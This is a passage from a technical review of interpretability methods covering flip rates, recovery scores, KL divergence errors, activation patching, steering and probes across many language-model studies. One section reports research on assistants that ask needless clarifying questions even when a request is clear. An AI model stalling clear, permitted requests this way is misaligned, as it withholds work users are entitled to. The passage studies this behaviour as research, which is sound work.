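Averaging over many prompts may not remove the jump. If most prompts have a threshold near 0.5, the flip rate rises sharply at the layer where recovery passes 0.5. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each layer has the same recovery on every prompt, the flip rate equals the recovery and rises just as gradually. So the steepness of a flip curve depends partly on which prompts the experimenter chose.

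*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a benchmark score with a cutoff can jump even if the underlying quantity never moves by more than a small amount. Heimersheim and Nanda show this effect in GPT-2 Medium, which they patched on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", plotting several scores by layer. The score based on the answer's rank jumped around layer 15, where the answer reached the top rank, and didn't respond to any other change. The answer's probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. The layer a reader would pick out therefore depends on which of these two scores they look at.

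Recovery scores in the last layers can be misleading. Copying the final vector at the answer position more or less copies the output, so recovery there is trivially close to 1. For this reason, *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves out the last layer when it patches activations to undo answer changes caused by a trained prefix.

Thavarasa and Sukumar recently reported both kinds of score for the same patches. In Gemma-3-12B, they added attention heads to a patch one at a time. A group of ten heads flipped 91% of answers, but the average recovery was only 0.58. This is consistent with answers flipping once recovery passes a threshold near 0.5. The ten heads seem to account for nearly all of the effect if judged by flip rate alone, but only a little over half if judged by recovery. Patching all the heads in the same layers at once gave a recovery of only 0.09, so some of the other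 heads probably counteract these ten.

Flip rates also saturate. In Qwen3-8B, patches that changed whether the rule's condition held flipped at least 95% of answers across a stretch of layers. Thavarasa and Sukumar had committed in advance to selecting the layer with the highest flip rate, so differences on single prompts determined which layer they chose. For one of the six languages they tested, the selected layer narrowly failed a control test that an earlier layer passed.

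A count of restored answers can also hide partial effects. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examines answers that change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Patching restored the original answer in 43 of 60 cases in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers infer that the error passes through a narrow bottleneck in Llama and spreads through redundant pathways in the other two. That may be right, but Qwen's count would also be zero if every patch had recovered 40% of the logit difference and that wasn't enough to restore the answer. In a separate test on Qwen, the researchers restored 24 of 60 answers through attention and 29 through the MLPs, so at least some of the answers could be restored.

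A sharp curve is not always an artefact of a discrete score. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, the discrete score (the top-five overlap described earlier) changed gradually. A continuous measure, the change in direction of the final layer's activation, stayed flat for the first few layers and then rose sharply from layer 8. A classifier trained on the model's activations located the transition in the same place.

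Heimersheim and Nanda accept discrete scores at a later stage of research. While researchers are still searching for components, they need a score that measures partial effects. Once they have a complete hypothesis and patch everything it covers at once, they expect a nearly yes-or-no result, and all the scores should agree.

### When KL divergence helps and when it fails

KL is the natural choice when the researcher cares about the whole output rather than a particular pair of answers, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for this case. It also helps when some components act against the answer. Suppose helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and harmful heads subtract 2, so the full model reaches 4. A proposed explanation that includes only the helpful heads reaches 6, which looks better than full recovery, but KL counts the overshoot as a mismatch. When researchers average over prompts,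 overshoots and shortfalls in the logit difference can also cancel, while KL divergences can't because they are never negative.

In some studies, the choice between KL and another graded score makes little difference. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied parts of a model trained to follow instructions into its base model while keeping the input fixed. For components in the later layers, they scored the effect both by KL and by how far the copying moved an internal vector along a chosen direction. The two scores gave qualitatively similar patterns. Both are continuous, so the comparison doesn't show whether a flip rate would have picked out the same components.

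The choice of score did matter in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026), which builds models of intermediate size by patching layers from a large teacher model into a smaller student. The researchers chose which layers to patch using KL divergence from the teacher, prediction loss on ordinary text, or the cosine similarity of internal activations. On classification tasks, the two scores based on the model's output produced significantly better models than cosine similarity did. On text generation, prediction loss and cosine similarity did about as well as KL or worse, depending on the model.

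KL divergence becomes hard to interpret when the model is almost certain of its answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested whether a model's final answer depends on its written reasoning or comes straight from the prompt. They blocked the answer's attention to the prompt and measured the KL between the normal and blocked answer distributions. A large value was supposed to mean that the model bypassed its written reasoning.

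Jia and colleagues trained a model to repair code, and most of its answers were nearly deterministic. KL divergence depended strongly on the entropy of the model's normal answer distribution, but didn't consistently rise or fall with it. They concluded that large KL values can partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

This fits the KL curve in the earlier two-token example, which was nearly flat while the original answer stayed likely and steep once the other answer became more likely. With two possible answers and a clean logit difference of 10, a patch that lowers the difference to 7 gives a KL of 0.0007 nats, while one that lowers it to −7 gives 7 nats. When the clean answer is nearly certain, KL is therefore either almost zero or very large, and its average over prompts depends mostly on how many prompts have large values.

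Jia and colleagues preferred a gradient-based measure, which estimates how much of the answer's sensitivity comes from the prompt and how much from the written reasoning. It varied more smoothly over the same range of entropies. Smoothness alone doesn't make a measure more accurate, so they also checked the measures on questions where a misleading hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order as these rates, while a KL measure of how much each model needed its written reasoning reversed the order. Two models are too few for a strong test, and they still use KL as a secondary measure because it can be calculated without access to a model's weights.

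## What near-zero divergence means when the answer has flipped

Suppose an experimenter patches an activation, sees the greedy answer change from "Paris" to "Rome", and measures a KL divergence of 0.001 nats between the two runs. Unless there was an exact tie, the distribution must have changed too, because a greedy answer is the distribution's top token. Most of the possible explanations for a changed answer with such a small divergence are mundane.

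### A nearly undecided model

The quickest check uses Sharma's formula, which takes the top two probabilities of the original run and gives the smallest KL at which the top token can change. If the measured KL is tiny but above that minimum, the top two tokens were nearly tied, which is enough to explain the flip. If the measured KL is below the minimum, either the KL and the flip come from different distributions or one of them is wrong.

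With many prompts, the experimenter can sort the flips by starting margin. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) did this for small changes to French inputs, grouping correctly answered items into quarters by the probability margin between the top two candidate answers. Flips were much rarer in the quarters with larger margins, although Gemma-3-4B-it still had a noticeable number in the second-lowest quarter. The study edited text rather than activations, but the same sorting works for patches. If flips at near-zero KL are just as common where margins are wide, near ties can't explain them.

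### An answer and a divergence from different places

In a multiple-choice test with low label mass, the answer can flip from A to B while the KL over the whole vocabulary stays near zero, as shown earlier. Researchers can check for this by printing the label mass and recomputing the KL over the permitted options alone, which is how Yang, Levy and colleagues compute it.

Averaging over positions can hide flips too. If one position in a 200-token text has a KL of 0.4 nats and the rest have none, the mean is only 0.002, yet the top choice at that position could have flipped away from a token with probability 0.9. Listing the KL at each position would expose the change, but the mean alone still gives an upper bound. Because KL is never negative, no position can have a KL greater than the mean multiplied by the number of positions. If the mean over 200 positions is 0.000002, no position can exceed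 0.0004 nats, so any flip in that text must have been a near tie.

The same calculation applies to averages over prompts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts flip with a KL of 0.5 nats each and the others have 0.0001. The mean is 0.0026, which is typical of neither group, so the experimenter should report the flipped prompts separately. In Wu and Xu's comparison of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, however, the mean was so low that the three prompts that flipped can't have averaged more than about 0.0017 nats.

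Sometimes the experimenter measures the KL too early. If both runs begin with "The answer is", the KL at the first token may be close to zero even though the runs later name different cities. The same problem arises with numbers written one digit at a time, since a patch that changes 412 to 418 need not affect the first digit. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model picks the larger of several numbers, scores its patches by the first token, the leading digit. When the researchers switch components off instead, they check the whole number the model writes.

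Divergence is best measured at the first token where the two texts differ. Both runs have the same prefix up to that token, so the limits on a single distribution apply there.

Teacher forcing can hide a changed answer in another way. Suppose the patched model, when generating freely, writes 7 instead of 9 halfway through a calculation and so reaches a different result. If we score both runs on the original text, which contains the 9, both may assign nearly all the probability to the original result. The KL at the final answer is then close to zero, even though the patched and original models would generate different answers.

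### Chance and parsing

If the system samples its tokens, an answer can change when nothing else has. Two independent draws from a distribution with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 differ 48% of the time, even though the KL divergence is exactly zero. Taking the majority of several samples reduces the problem, but in 20 draws from this distribution, the less probable answer still wins a majority about 13% of the time. Running the unpatched model twice with different random seeds shows how often its answer changes by chance, and only flips beyond that rate need an explanation. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because it involves no sampling.

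The program that extracts an answer from the text can also create flips, for example by treating "36 J" and "36.0 J" as different. Mishra and colleagues note that their flip rate depends on this program and on how the model generates text, and they use the rate only as a secondary check. They also point out that a divergence over free-form answers is an estimate. It requires either repeated sampling or the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and both introduce error.

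### Truncation, rounding and coding errors

Many programs save only the most probable tokens and merge the rest into a single entry. In an extreme invented example, a patch changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05. The top token changes, and the full KL is 0.36 nats. A program that saved only the original top token would record 0.4 and 0.6 before and after the patch, and report a KL of zero. Saving more tokens largely solves this. Felicio kept 64 tokens and an entry for the remainder, and the KL over the full vocabulary was typically only 0.3% larger than the KL over those entries.

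Rounding error is harder to spot. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a library that researchers commonly use to run language models. The usual formulas add and subtract numbers far larger than the result, so when two distributions are nearly equal, the result is mostly rounding error. For common families of distributions in 32-bit arithmetic, 86% of values were off by at least 1% when the true KL was about $10^{-7}$. Below $10^{-10}$, about three in ten came out negative. In 16-bit FP16, these errors began at divergences about ten thousand times larger. The usual advice is to replace negative values with zero, which makes an unreliable number look exact.

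The same problem occurred with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and two versions of it compressed to 8 bits. PyTorch's KL function returned negative values at 30% of tokens for one version and 12% for the other. Correcting the function alone didn't help much because the FP16 probabilities it received were already too coarse, so the KL has to be computed directly from the logits.

These errors matter for patching when researchers use KL to rank many small effects. In tests on GPT-2 models, Yang, Tang and colleagues cut one connection between components at a time and recorded the KL from the normal output. In 32-bit arithmetic, between 19% and 59% of the scores were negative or more than 10% off, depending on the task and model. Nearly all of these scores were below about $10^{-6}$, and the thousand strongest connections stayed the same. In FP16, only 38% of the connections ranked in the top thousand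 for GPT-2 Medium belonged in the top thousand.

Rounding in 32 bits is thus far too small to hide a confident flip, but the default setting of PyTorch's KL function can hide one. It divides the summed KL by the number of entries, which for a single next-token distribution is the vocabulary size. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, so a KL of 0.368 nats, enough to overturn a 90–10 preference, would appear as 0.0000024. With this setting, the function returned exactly zero for both 8-bit versions.

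Errors can also make the divergence too large. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL values for Pythia-160M because some very small probabilities were rounded to zero. The paper presents logit and probability differences instead, though its KL experiments led to much the same conclusions. Recomputing the KL from the logits in 64-bit arithmetic and summing over the whole vocabulary catches most errors in this group.

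### The partner-expertise study

Four literature searches, which were not exhaustive, found no paper that documents a confident greedy answer flipping at near-zero KL. Such a flip is mathematically impossible. Felicio checked 2.76 million positions in real models where the top token had changed, and at every one the probability that moved was at least half the margin.

The closest thing to an example is *Encoded Early, Used Late*, the study mentioned earlier in which KL stayed around $10^{-8}$ while the top-five overlap fell to about 0.67. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, was just as small. In the study, Llama-3.3-70B played both sides of conversations about planning research, with characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. The researchers then added the difference between the activations for two levels of partner expertise to the residual stream just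 before the model's next message.

This experiment doesn't show that an answer flipped. The model was writing the opening of a chat message rather than answering a question, and the paper doesn't report whether the top token changed. An overlap of 0.67 means about 1.7 of the top five tokens were replaced on average, and those could all have ranked near the bottom of the five.

A very peaked distribution could in principle produce both numbers. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others can change places while barely changing the KL. But for a KL of $10^{-8}$, the other tokens would together have only about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ of the probability if the patch moved the leader's logit by 0.1 nats relative to all of them, and about $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ if it moved by 1 nat. That is hard to believe for the first word of a chat message, which could usually begin in many ways, especially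 since the final-layer vector changed direction a lot, by roughly 53° for the later patches.

Near ties don't explain this any better. At this KL, two tokens with probabilities of about 5% each could swap ranks only if their logits started within 0.001 nats of each other, and such a close tie would have to occur among the top five tokens in one conversation after another.

A more ordinary possibility is that the software divided the KL by the vocabulary size. Llama-3.3 has 128,256 tokens, so a reported $10^{-8}$ would mean a true KL of about 0.0013 nats. A patch would produce roughly this value if it moved the logit of a top token with probability 0.99 by 0.5 nats relative to the others. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't describe how the researchers computed the divergence. The top token's probability and a KL recomputed from the logits would show whether it is correct.

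None of these explanations allows a confident answer to flip while the divergence stays near zero. If the distribution was extremely peaked, the top token can't have changed. If the top tokens were nearly tied, it might have changed, but neither token was much more probable than the other. And if the software divided the divergence by the vocabulary size, the actual divergence was much larger than reported.

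### Recovery when the clean and corrupted scores nearly coincide

A near-zero difference between two runs also causes trouble in activation patching, because recovery divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. Suppose the logit difference is 2.00 in the clean run and 1.99 in the corrupted run, and a patch lowers it to 1.59. The recovery is

$$\frac{1.59-1.99}{2.00-1.99} = -40.$$

With a gap of 8, as in the earlier Paris example, the same change of 0.4 would give a recovery of −0.05. If 99 other prompts each have a recovery of 0.3, this one prompt lowers the average to −0.10, which makes the patch appear harmful. Dividing the total improvement by the total gap instead gives 0.30 if the other gaps are all 8.

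Rounding is especially likely to distort patching results when the answer flips at a near tie. Suppose the logit difference is +0.125 in the clean run and −0.125 in the corrupted one. The flip makes the prompt look suitable for patching, but the gap between the runs is only 0.25. If BF16 rounds the logits to steps of 0.125, the recovery can only be a multiple of 0.5, such as 0, 0.5 or 1. A plot of recovery by layer would then look like a staircase even if every layer contributed gradually.

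In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) encountered this problem while studying how models weigh conflicting sources. Qwen 32B read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, then gave its own estimate. To see which parts of the chat mattered, Pradhan and Goley added noise to the words in which one analyst described methods and statistics, then restored the clean activations one layer at a time. Their score was the expected first digit of the estimate, calculated by multiplying each digit from 0 to 9 by its probability and adding the results.

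In some cases the noise hardly changed the expected digit. If it went from 4.70 to 4.69, a restoration that brought it to 4.80 would have a recovery of 11. Pradhan and Goley therefore *winsorized* the results, replacing everything below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the value at that percentile. This limits the extremes but doesn't fix the small denominators that cause them. With 224 cases to a curve, it changes about 11 at each end, and a meaningless ratio within the normal range stays unchanged. The marketing scenarios still had widely scattered values for this reason. The main result seems safe, though, because influence passed from the analyst's words to the final position at about the same depth in all nine combinations of subject and presentation.

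Other researchers leave out the cases with the smallest gaps. *Encoded Early, Used Late* measures its patches by a trained classifier's confidence, and drops the 20.1% of layer and turn combinations in which the two unpatched runs differ by less than 0.05. Such a cutoff is easy to defend if the result doesn't depend on it. *SPACE* (2026), a study of memory in video models, repeated its main comparison with three different cutoffs. Its method stayed ahead each time, but its lead ranged from 0.0145 to 0.0322, compared with 0.0150 when every case was included.

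Choosing prompts that differ enough from the start is better still. The gap in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* averaged 10 to 13 logits, so rounding and small side effects would barely change it.

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, avoided the division by switching to a yes-or-no score. Their models judge which of two passages has the same author as a third. After each patch, the researchers checked only whether the model still ranked the right passage higher. This score can't become arbitrarily large, but it brings back the threshold effects described earlier.

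### Is the effect discrete?

Anyone who takes a near-zero KL as proof of a discrete effect has to rule out calculation errors, low label mass, mismatched positions, averaging, sampling and parsing as explanations. When the greedy answer and an accurate near-zero KL come from the same position and the same set of tokens, the answer can flip only if the top options were nearly tied, because a confident flip would raise the KL well above zero.

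A flip at a near tie gives very little evidence about whether the model responded in a step, since we would expect a gradual response to produce the same flip.

If a patch made the model switch internally between two confident states, the KL divergence should be large. For example, going from 95% "Paris" and 5% "Rome" to the reverse would give a KL of 2.65 nats. A near-zero KL is therefore evidence against such a switch, at least at the position where the experimenter measured the KL.

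Flips at near ties can still be informative if they go mostly one way. A random disturbance moves the margin towards the runner-up about half the time, so one large enough to overcome the margins should flip about half of such answers. A patch that moves the margin just as far but flips 95% of them must be pushing towards a particular answer. But the change in the margin would also show this on every prompt, including those where the answer didn't flip.

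When a KL divergence of only 0.0002 nats accompanies a change from "Paris" to "Rome", the new answer can change the rest of the text. The KL divergence at the position of the flip can't measure that later effect, because the model hasn't yet processed the new token.

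## Experiments that locate where the answer is selected

Researchers usually try to locate where a model selects its answer by searching layer by layer for the point at which the answer becomes readable or a patch begins to flip it. That layer may not be where the selection happens, because a patch can flip an answer at a layer that doesn't yet contain it, or many layers after the model has selected it.

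### Four methods and what they can show

*Vocabulary projection*, also known as the logit lens, applies the model's last steps early. The experimenter takes the residual-stream vector $x_\ell$ at some layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ straight away:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell).$$

Projection gives a logit for every token at every layer. It changes nothing in the model, so it can't show whether later layers use what it finds. It can also miss information that the model holds in another form. For example, a layer might encode that a condition is false well before any layer encodes the word the model should output as a result. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations, can detect such information, but it also leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show whether later layers use that information.

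*Last-token patching* replaces the residual-stream vector at the last position of the prompt with the one from a donor run, one layer at a time. The model predicts its next token from this position. *Component patching* replaces only the output of a single attention head or MLP.

*Steering* needs no donor prompt. The experimenter finds a direction $d$, for example the average difference between activations that lead to one answer and activations that lead to another. They then add a multiple of it, or move the activation to a chosen value $c$ along it (with $d$ scaled to length one):

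$$x' = x + \alpha d \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x + (c - d\cdot x)\,d.$$

| Method | A positive result shows that | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection or a probe | The answer is readable at that layer | The model uses it |
| Last-token patching | The donor's vector is sufficient to change the answer | The vector held the answer or only something that leads to it |
| Copying one component into a run without the answer | The component is sufficient to restore the answer | The model needs it |
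| Replacing one component in a run with the answer | The component is necessary | It could produce the answer alone |
| Steering | A push along that direction is sufficient | The model ordinarily uses that direction |

### Why every last-token sweep ends in flips

In a last-token sweep, if the two prompts end in the same word, both runs start with the same vector at that position, so copying it before the first layer changes nothing. Copying it after the last layer also copies the donor's next-token distribution. If the donor gives a different next token, the flip rate has to rise from zero to one between these two points however the model works, so only the position and shape of the rise provide information about the model.

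Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, patched a small Qwen2.5 model that they had trained to play tic-tac-toe. They built 100 pairs of boards that differ in the position of one piece and have different best moves, then copied the vector at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model played the best move for the board the vector came from in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. They conclude that the decision lies in the late layers.

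However, without a patch, the model found the best move on only 72 of the 100 boards. If it does about as well on the donor boards, a patch that exactly reproduced its output on the donor board would produce the donor's best move about 72 times. The observed 66 is close to that, so the vector at layer 25 may already have contained the model's chosen move, with the last layers only passing it on. The model could have chosen the move anywhere between layers 21 and 25, or earlier at another position.

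One control complicates this reading, because Nagar and Tan counted only 12 successes in 100 when the donor was an unrelated board. According to their appendix, the model produced the unrelated board's own move in these cases. If that is right, the vector can't have held a finished move, because copying it would have transferred the unrelated move about as often as the paired one. Their main text says only that the unrelated donor shifted the prediction in 12 cases. If they counted the paired board's best move as a success, 12 is close to the unpatched rate of 10 and fits simple copying.

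The temporal-conflict study, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, reports a finer sweep that draws on 8,746 changes of office, such as a company replacing its chief executive. The researchers selected cases in which a model preferred the former office-holder when asked who holds the post, but the newer one when the question included a date. They then copied the last-token vector from the dated question into the undated one.

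| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Flips at the peak | Layers within 5 points of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0–27 | 23 | 72% | 22–27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–27 | 23 | 85% | 22–27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0–31 | 30 | 82% | 18–31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–31 | 31 | 82% | 23–31 |

In all four models, flip rates stay high through the last layer, as expected if a late patch copies the donor's output. In Llama, the flip rate peaks at the last layer. The peak is therefore weak evidence of where the model selects its answer, and the first layer with a high flip rate is more informative.

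The rate stays below 100% even in the last layer, probably because the study scores each answer by averaging the log probability over all the tokens of the name. A patch to the last layer's output at one position can change only the first token's log probability.

When patching the last position, the first layer with a high flip rate shows only when the information reaches that position. Thavarasa and Sukumar gave Gemma-3-4B a rule, eight examples and a number to classify. Patching the number's position flipped the most answers at layers 14 and 15 (75% to 83%) and had no effect by layer 20. Patches at the last position began to work at about the layer where patches at the number stopped working, so a sweep of the last position alone would have placed the start of this process about five layers too late.

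### Telling a condition apart from an answer

Thavarasa and Sukumar tested what a patched vector contains. The original prompt has the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and a number such as 7, so the answer is "dog". They took vectors from three donor prompts, two of which reverse the rule.

| Donor prompt | Condition | Donor's answer | Result if the vector holds the condition | Result if it holds the answer |
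|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, small number | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, large number | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, small number | False | dog | cat | dog |

The ordinary donor, with the same rule and a small number, should flip the answer whether the layer holds the condition or the answer, so a sweep with this donor alone can't distinguish the two. A donor with swapped rules can, because if the vector holds only "the condition is false", the later layers still apply the original rule and output "cat", although the donor itself would have answered "dog".

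In Gemma-3-4B, the change was abrupt. At layers 20 to 22, the donor with a swapped rule and a large number flipped no answers, while the donor with a swapped rule and a small number flipped 97% to 100%. At layer 23, the large-number donor flipped 99% and the small-number donor flipped none. So a patch at layer 22 could flip nearly every answer even though the model had not yet turned the condition into a word. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that being able to flip an answer by patching a layer does not show that the model selects the answer there.

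The researchers repeated the test in three models and six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met criteria fixed in advance. In Gemma-3-4B, they also found a layer that carries the condition for other rules: other number thresholds, membership of a set of numbers, whether a letter is a vowel, and a rule with three possible answers. They kept only items for which the model answered all four prompts correctly, so the results describe rules the model follows successfully.

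In the other models, the change from condition to answer takes several layers. Qwen3-8B follows the condition most clearly at layer 23 and the answer from layer 30. Between those layers, the ordinary donor still flips at least 95% of answers, but the donor with a swapped rule and a small number becomes much less effective. This is probably because these layers hold some of both the condition and the answer, which would mean that no single layer selects the answer. In the ordinary donor, the false condition and the word "cat" both favour "cat", whereas in the swapped donor the condition favours "cat" and the word favours "dog".

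The layer can also depend on the language of the prompt. In Gemma-3-12B, patches began to follow the answer at layer 29 for Chinese prompts, layer 32 for English, Hindi and Tamil, and layer 35 for Indonesian and Sinhala. The possible answers were the same English words for all six prompt languages.

### Steering at layers where patching does nothing

In the temporal-conflict study, the researchers also averaged the difference between the peak-layer activations for dated and undated questions, then added this vector while the model read an undated question. They tested adding it at the peak layer and at layer 2 or 3, where patching had almost no effect.

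| Model | Patching at the early layer | Steering at the early layer | Steering at the peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | 59% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 67% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 45% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 36% | 36% |

Steering flipped at least as many answers at the early layer as at the peak, though only Mistral's difference was statistically significant. On their own, the steering results would suggest that the model selects the answer by layer 3, but patching suggests that it does so much later.

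The residual stream can explain the disagreement, since a vector added at layer 2 remains in the sum at layer 23. Steering early supplies what the model would normally compute over many layers. Patching at layer 2 can copy only what the donor run has computed by then, which is very little at the last position. So successful steering shows where an intervention can change the answer, but the model may normally select the answer elsewhere.

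The steering direction matters, but perhaps less than the flip rates suggest. With the steering strength tuned on the same cases, the fitted direction flipped 29% to 62% of answers, depending on the model, and a random vector of equal length flipped 18% to 31%. In Mistral, the figures were 29% and 24%. Many of the choices between former and current office-holders may have been near ties, which almost any perturbation can flip.

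Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, steered a different choice, whether a model replies with an action or a question. Their models act as assistants in a small workspace and often ask which item the user means when only one fits. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict whether the model would ask, then steered with the probe's direction. They chose the best layer on training cases and tested it on new cases in which the model had asked needlessly.

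The experiment used two strengths. The milder one set the activation's value along the direction to the average for cases in which the model acted. The stronger one went past this average by the distance between the asking and acting averages. For example, if asking cases average 0 and acting cases average 10, the milder strength sets the value to 10 and the stronger one sets it to 20.

| Model | Layer | Flips at the milder strength | Flips at the stronger strength |
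|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 of 26 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 75% | 100% |

The high rates come from the stronger setting. Setting the direction to a value typical of acting made four of the five models act in at most a fifth of cases. If the direction captured everything that separates asking from acting, the typical value should have made them act in most cases. Phi-4 asked needless questions on far fewer clear requests than the other models did (36%, compared with 84% to 90%), so its choices between asking and acting may have been closer to begin with.

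Random directions flipped no answers at these layers, but Zavattari and colleagues ran this control only at the milder strength. They note that the random directions also moved the activation less. The control shows that the procedure itself doesn't cause flips, but an equally large push in another direction might.

The range of effective layers differed between models. In Phi-4, steering at layers 22 to 34 flipped every answer, so the flip rate doesn't single out any layer in that range. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering flipped no answers at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. Layer 28 could be part of a narrow site, but it could equally be the start of a wide range like Phi-4's, because the researchers tested no higher layer.

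Finding an effective layer also does not show where to retrain a model. Zavattari and colleagues trained small weight changes to stop the needless questions. Confining the changes to the effective layers met all their criteria in Qwen2.5-3B but failed in Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, where changes across all layers usually worked.

### Readable information that has no effect

In the same assistants, a fact relevant to the answer is easy to read from the activations but apparently does not affect the answer. Zavattari and colleagues trained another probe to detect whether a request was ambiguous. In four of the models, the probe classified clear requests as clear even when the model went on to ask about them. Pushing the activation towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 needless questions in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in Gemma-2-2B. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" when the model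 had acted without asking produced no questions in 13 cases in Qwen2.5-3B and one question in 12 cases in Gemma-2-2B.

They conclude that the models recognise a clear request and ask anyway. That's plausible, but the reverse test is small, and a probe's direction may not be the one the model uses. In Gemma, the probe that predicted asking almost perfectly gave a direction that flipped only 9 of 76 answers at the milder strength, while a direction taken from the difference between the instructions "always ask" and "never ask" flipped all 76. A direction that predicts a choice well can therefore be poor at changing it, so an ineffective "ambiguous" direction doesn't prove that the model ignores ambiguity.

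Nagar and Tan found a similar gap in tic-tac-toe. A probe on the middle layers identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. But when Nagar and Tan steered the model along the average difference between boards with X to move and boards with O to move, it never switched from one player's moves to the other's at any of the six layers or several strengths they tried. Random vectors of the same length did disrupt the model's output at extreme strengths, so the steering was reaching the later computation.

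Sometimes a probe only recovers information that is obvious from the prompt. A simple classifier using the words of the prompt and basic facts about the items predicted almost as well as the probe whether Qwen2.5-3B would ask. Therefore, even if a probe can read an upcoming answer from a layer almost perfectly, this is weak evidence that the layer has computed the answer.

### Sufficient without being necessary

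All the layer sweeps above insert something into a run, so they test whether the insertion is sufficient to change the answer. They do not test whether the model needs a component, and a component can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse.

Suppose two attention heads each add 3 nats to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and add nothing otherwise. The rest of the model contributes a fixed amount, and the model answers "Paris" if the total is above zero.

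| Fixed contribution | Both heads active | One head active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 (Paris) | 1 (Paris) | −2 (Rome) |
| −4 | 2 (Paris) | −1 (Rome) | −4 (Rome) |

With a fixed contribution of −2, either head alone is sufficient to produce "Paris", so neither is necessary. With −4, the model needs both heads to produce "Paris", so each is necessary but not sufficient. This example proves that neither property implies the other.

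In both rows, one head accounts for 3 of the 6 nats of logit difference that separate the clean and corrupted runs, whether the experimenter copies it in or takes it out. The contrast between sufficient and necessary appears only when the experimenter asks whether the total logit difference crosses zero.

That no longer holds if the heads interact. Suppose the second head becomes active only when the first is missing. With a fixed contribution of −2, the clean run has a logit difference of 1. Removing the first head leaves the difference at 1 because the second takes over, so the first head looks unimportant. Yet copying the first head into the corrupted run raises the difference from −2 to 1, a full recovery. No choice of score resolves this disagreement between the two experiments, so the experimenter has to remove the heads together as well as one at a time.

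Patching more components can also weaken an effect. The effect of patching the ten attention heads in Gemma-3-12B mostly disappeared when the patch covered every head in the same layers, so a group of components may be insufficient to produce an effect even if a smaller group within it is sufficient.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers can search for the few directions within a vector that flip the most answers when copied, instead of copying the whole vector. The search can find directions that flip answers even though the model never uses them, a problem called the *subspace illusion*.

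In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates. The first depends on the prompt, but later layers don't use it. The second strongly affects the answer, but it is zero for every normal prompt. The original activation is $(-2, 0)$ and the donor's is $(2, 0)$. Replacing the whole original activation with the donor's changes only the first coordinate, so the answer stays the same.

If the experimenter instead copies only the position along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the answer flips. The original and donor differ by $2\sqrt2$ along it, so the patch adds 2 to both coordinates and produces $(0, 2)$, where the second coordinate is no longer zero. A search for effective directions would favour the diagonal, although neither coordinate selects the answer in normal use.

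The simplest check is to copy the whole vector at the same place. If copying one direction flips the answer but copying the whole vector doesn't, the direction has probably activated something that is normally dormant. Splitting the direction into parts and copying each one separately also helps.

Comparing with random directions gives weaker protection. Thavarasa and Sukumar report that their fitted direction for the condition recovered 0.67 of the logit difference, while a random direction of the same length recovered only 0.03. But the diagonal in the example would also outperform most random directions in a model with thousands of dimensions. More reassuringly, copying the whole vector at those layers flipped almost every answer, whereas in the example it flips none.

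They also ran a more demanding test of whether an intervention trained on one pair of words transfers to another. At the layers where patches begin to follow the answer, they trained subspaces of one to eight dimensions to swap "dog" and "cat". The subspaces did this perfectly on new items in all three models, but they swapped at most 1.3% of answers when applied to a rule with "fox" and "owl". Training on two pairs of words at once didn't improve transfer to "fox" and "owl".

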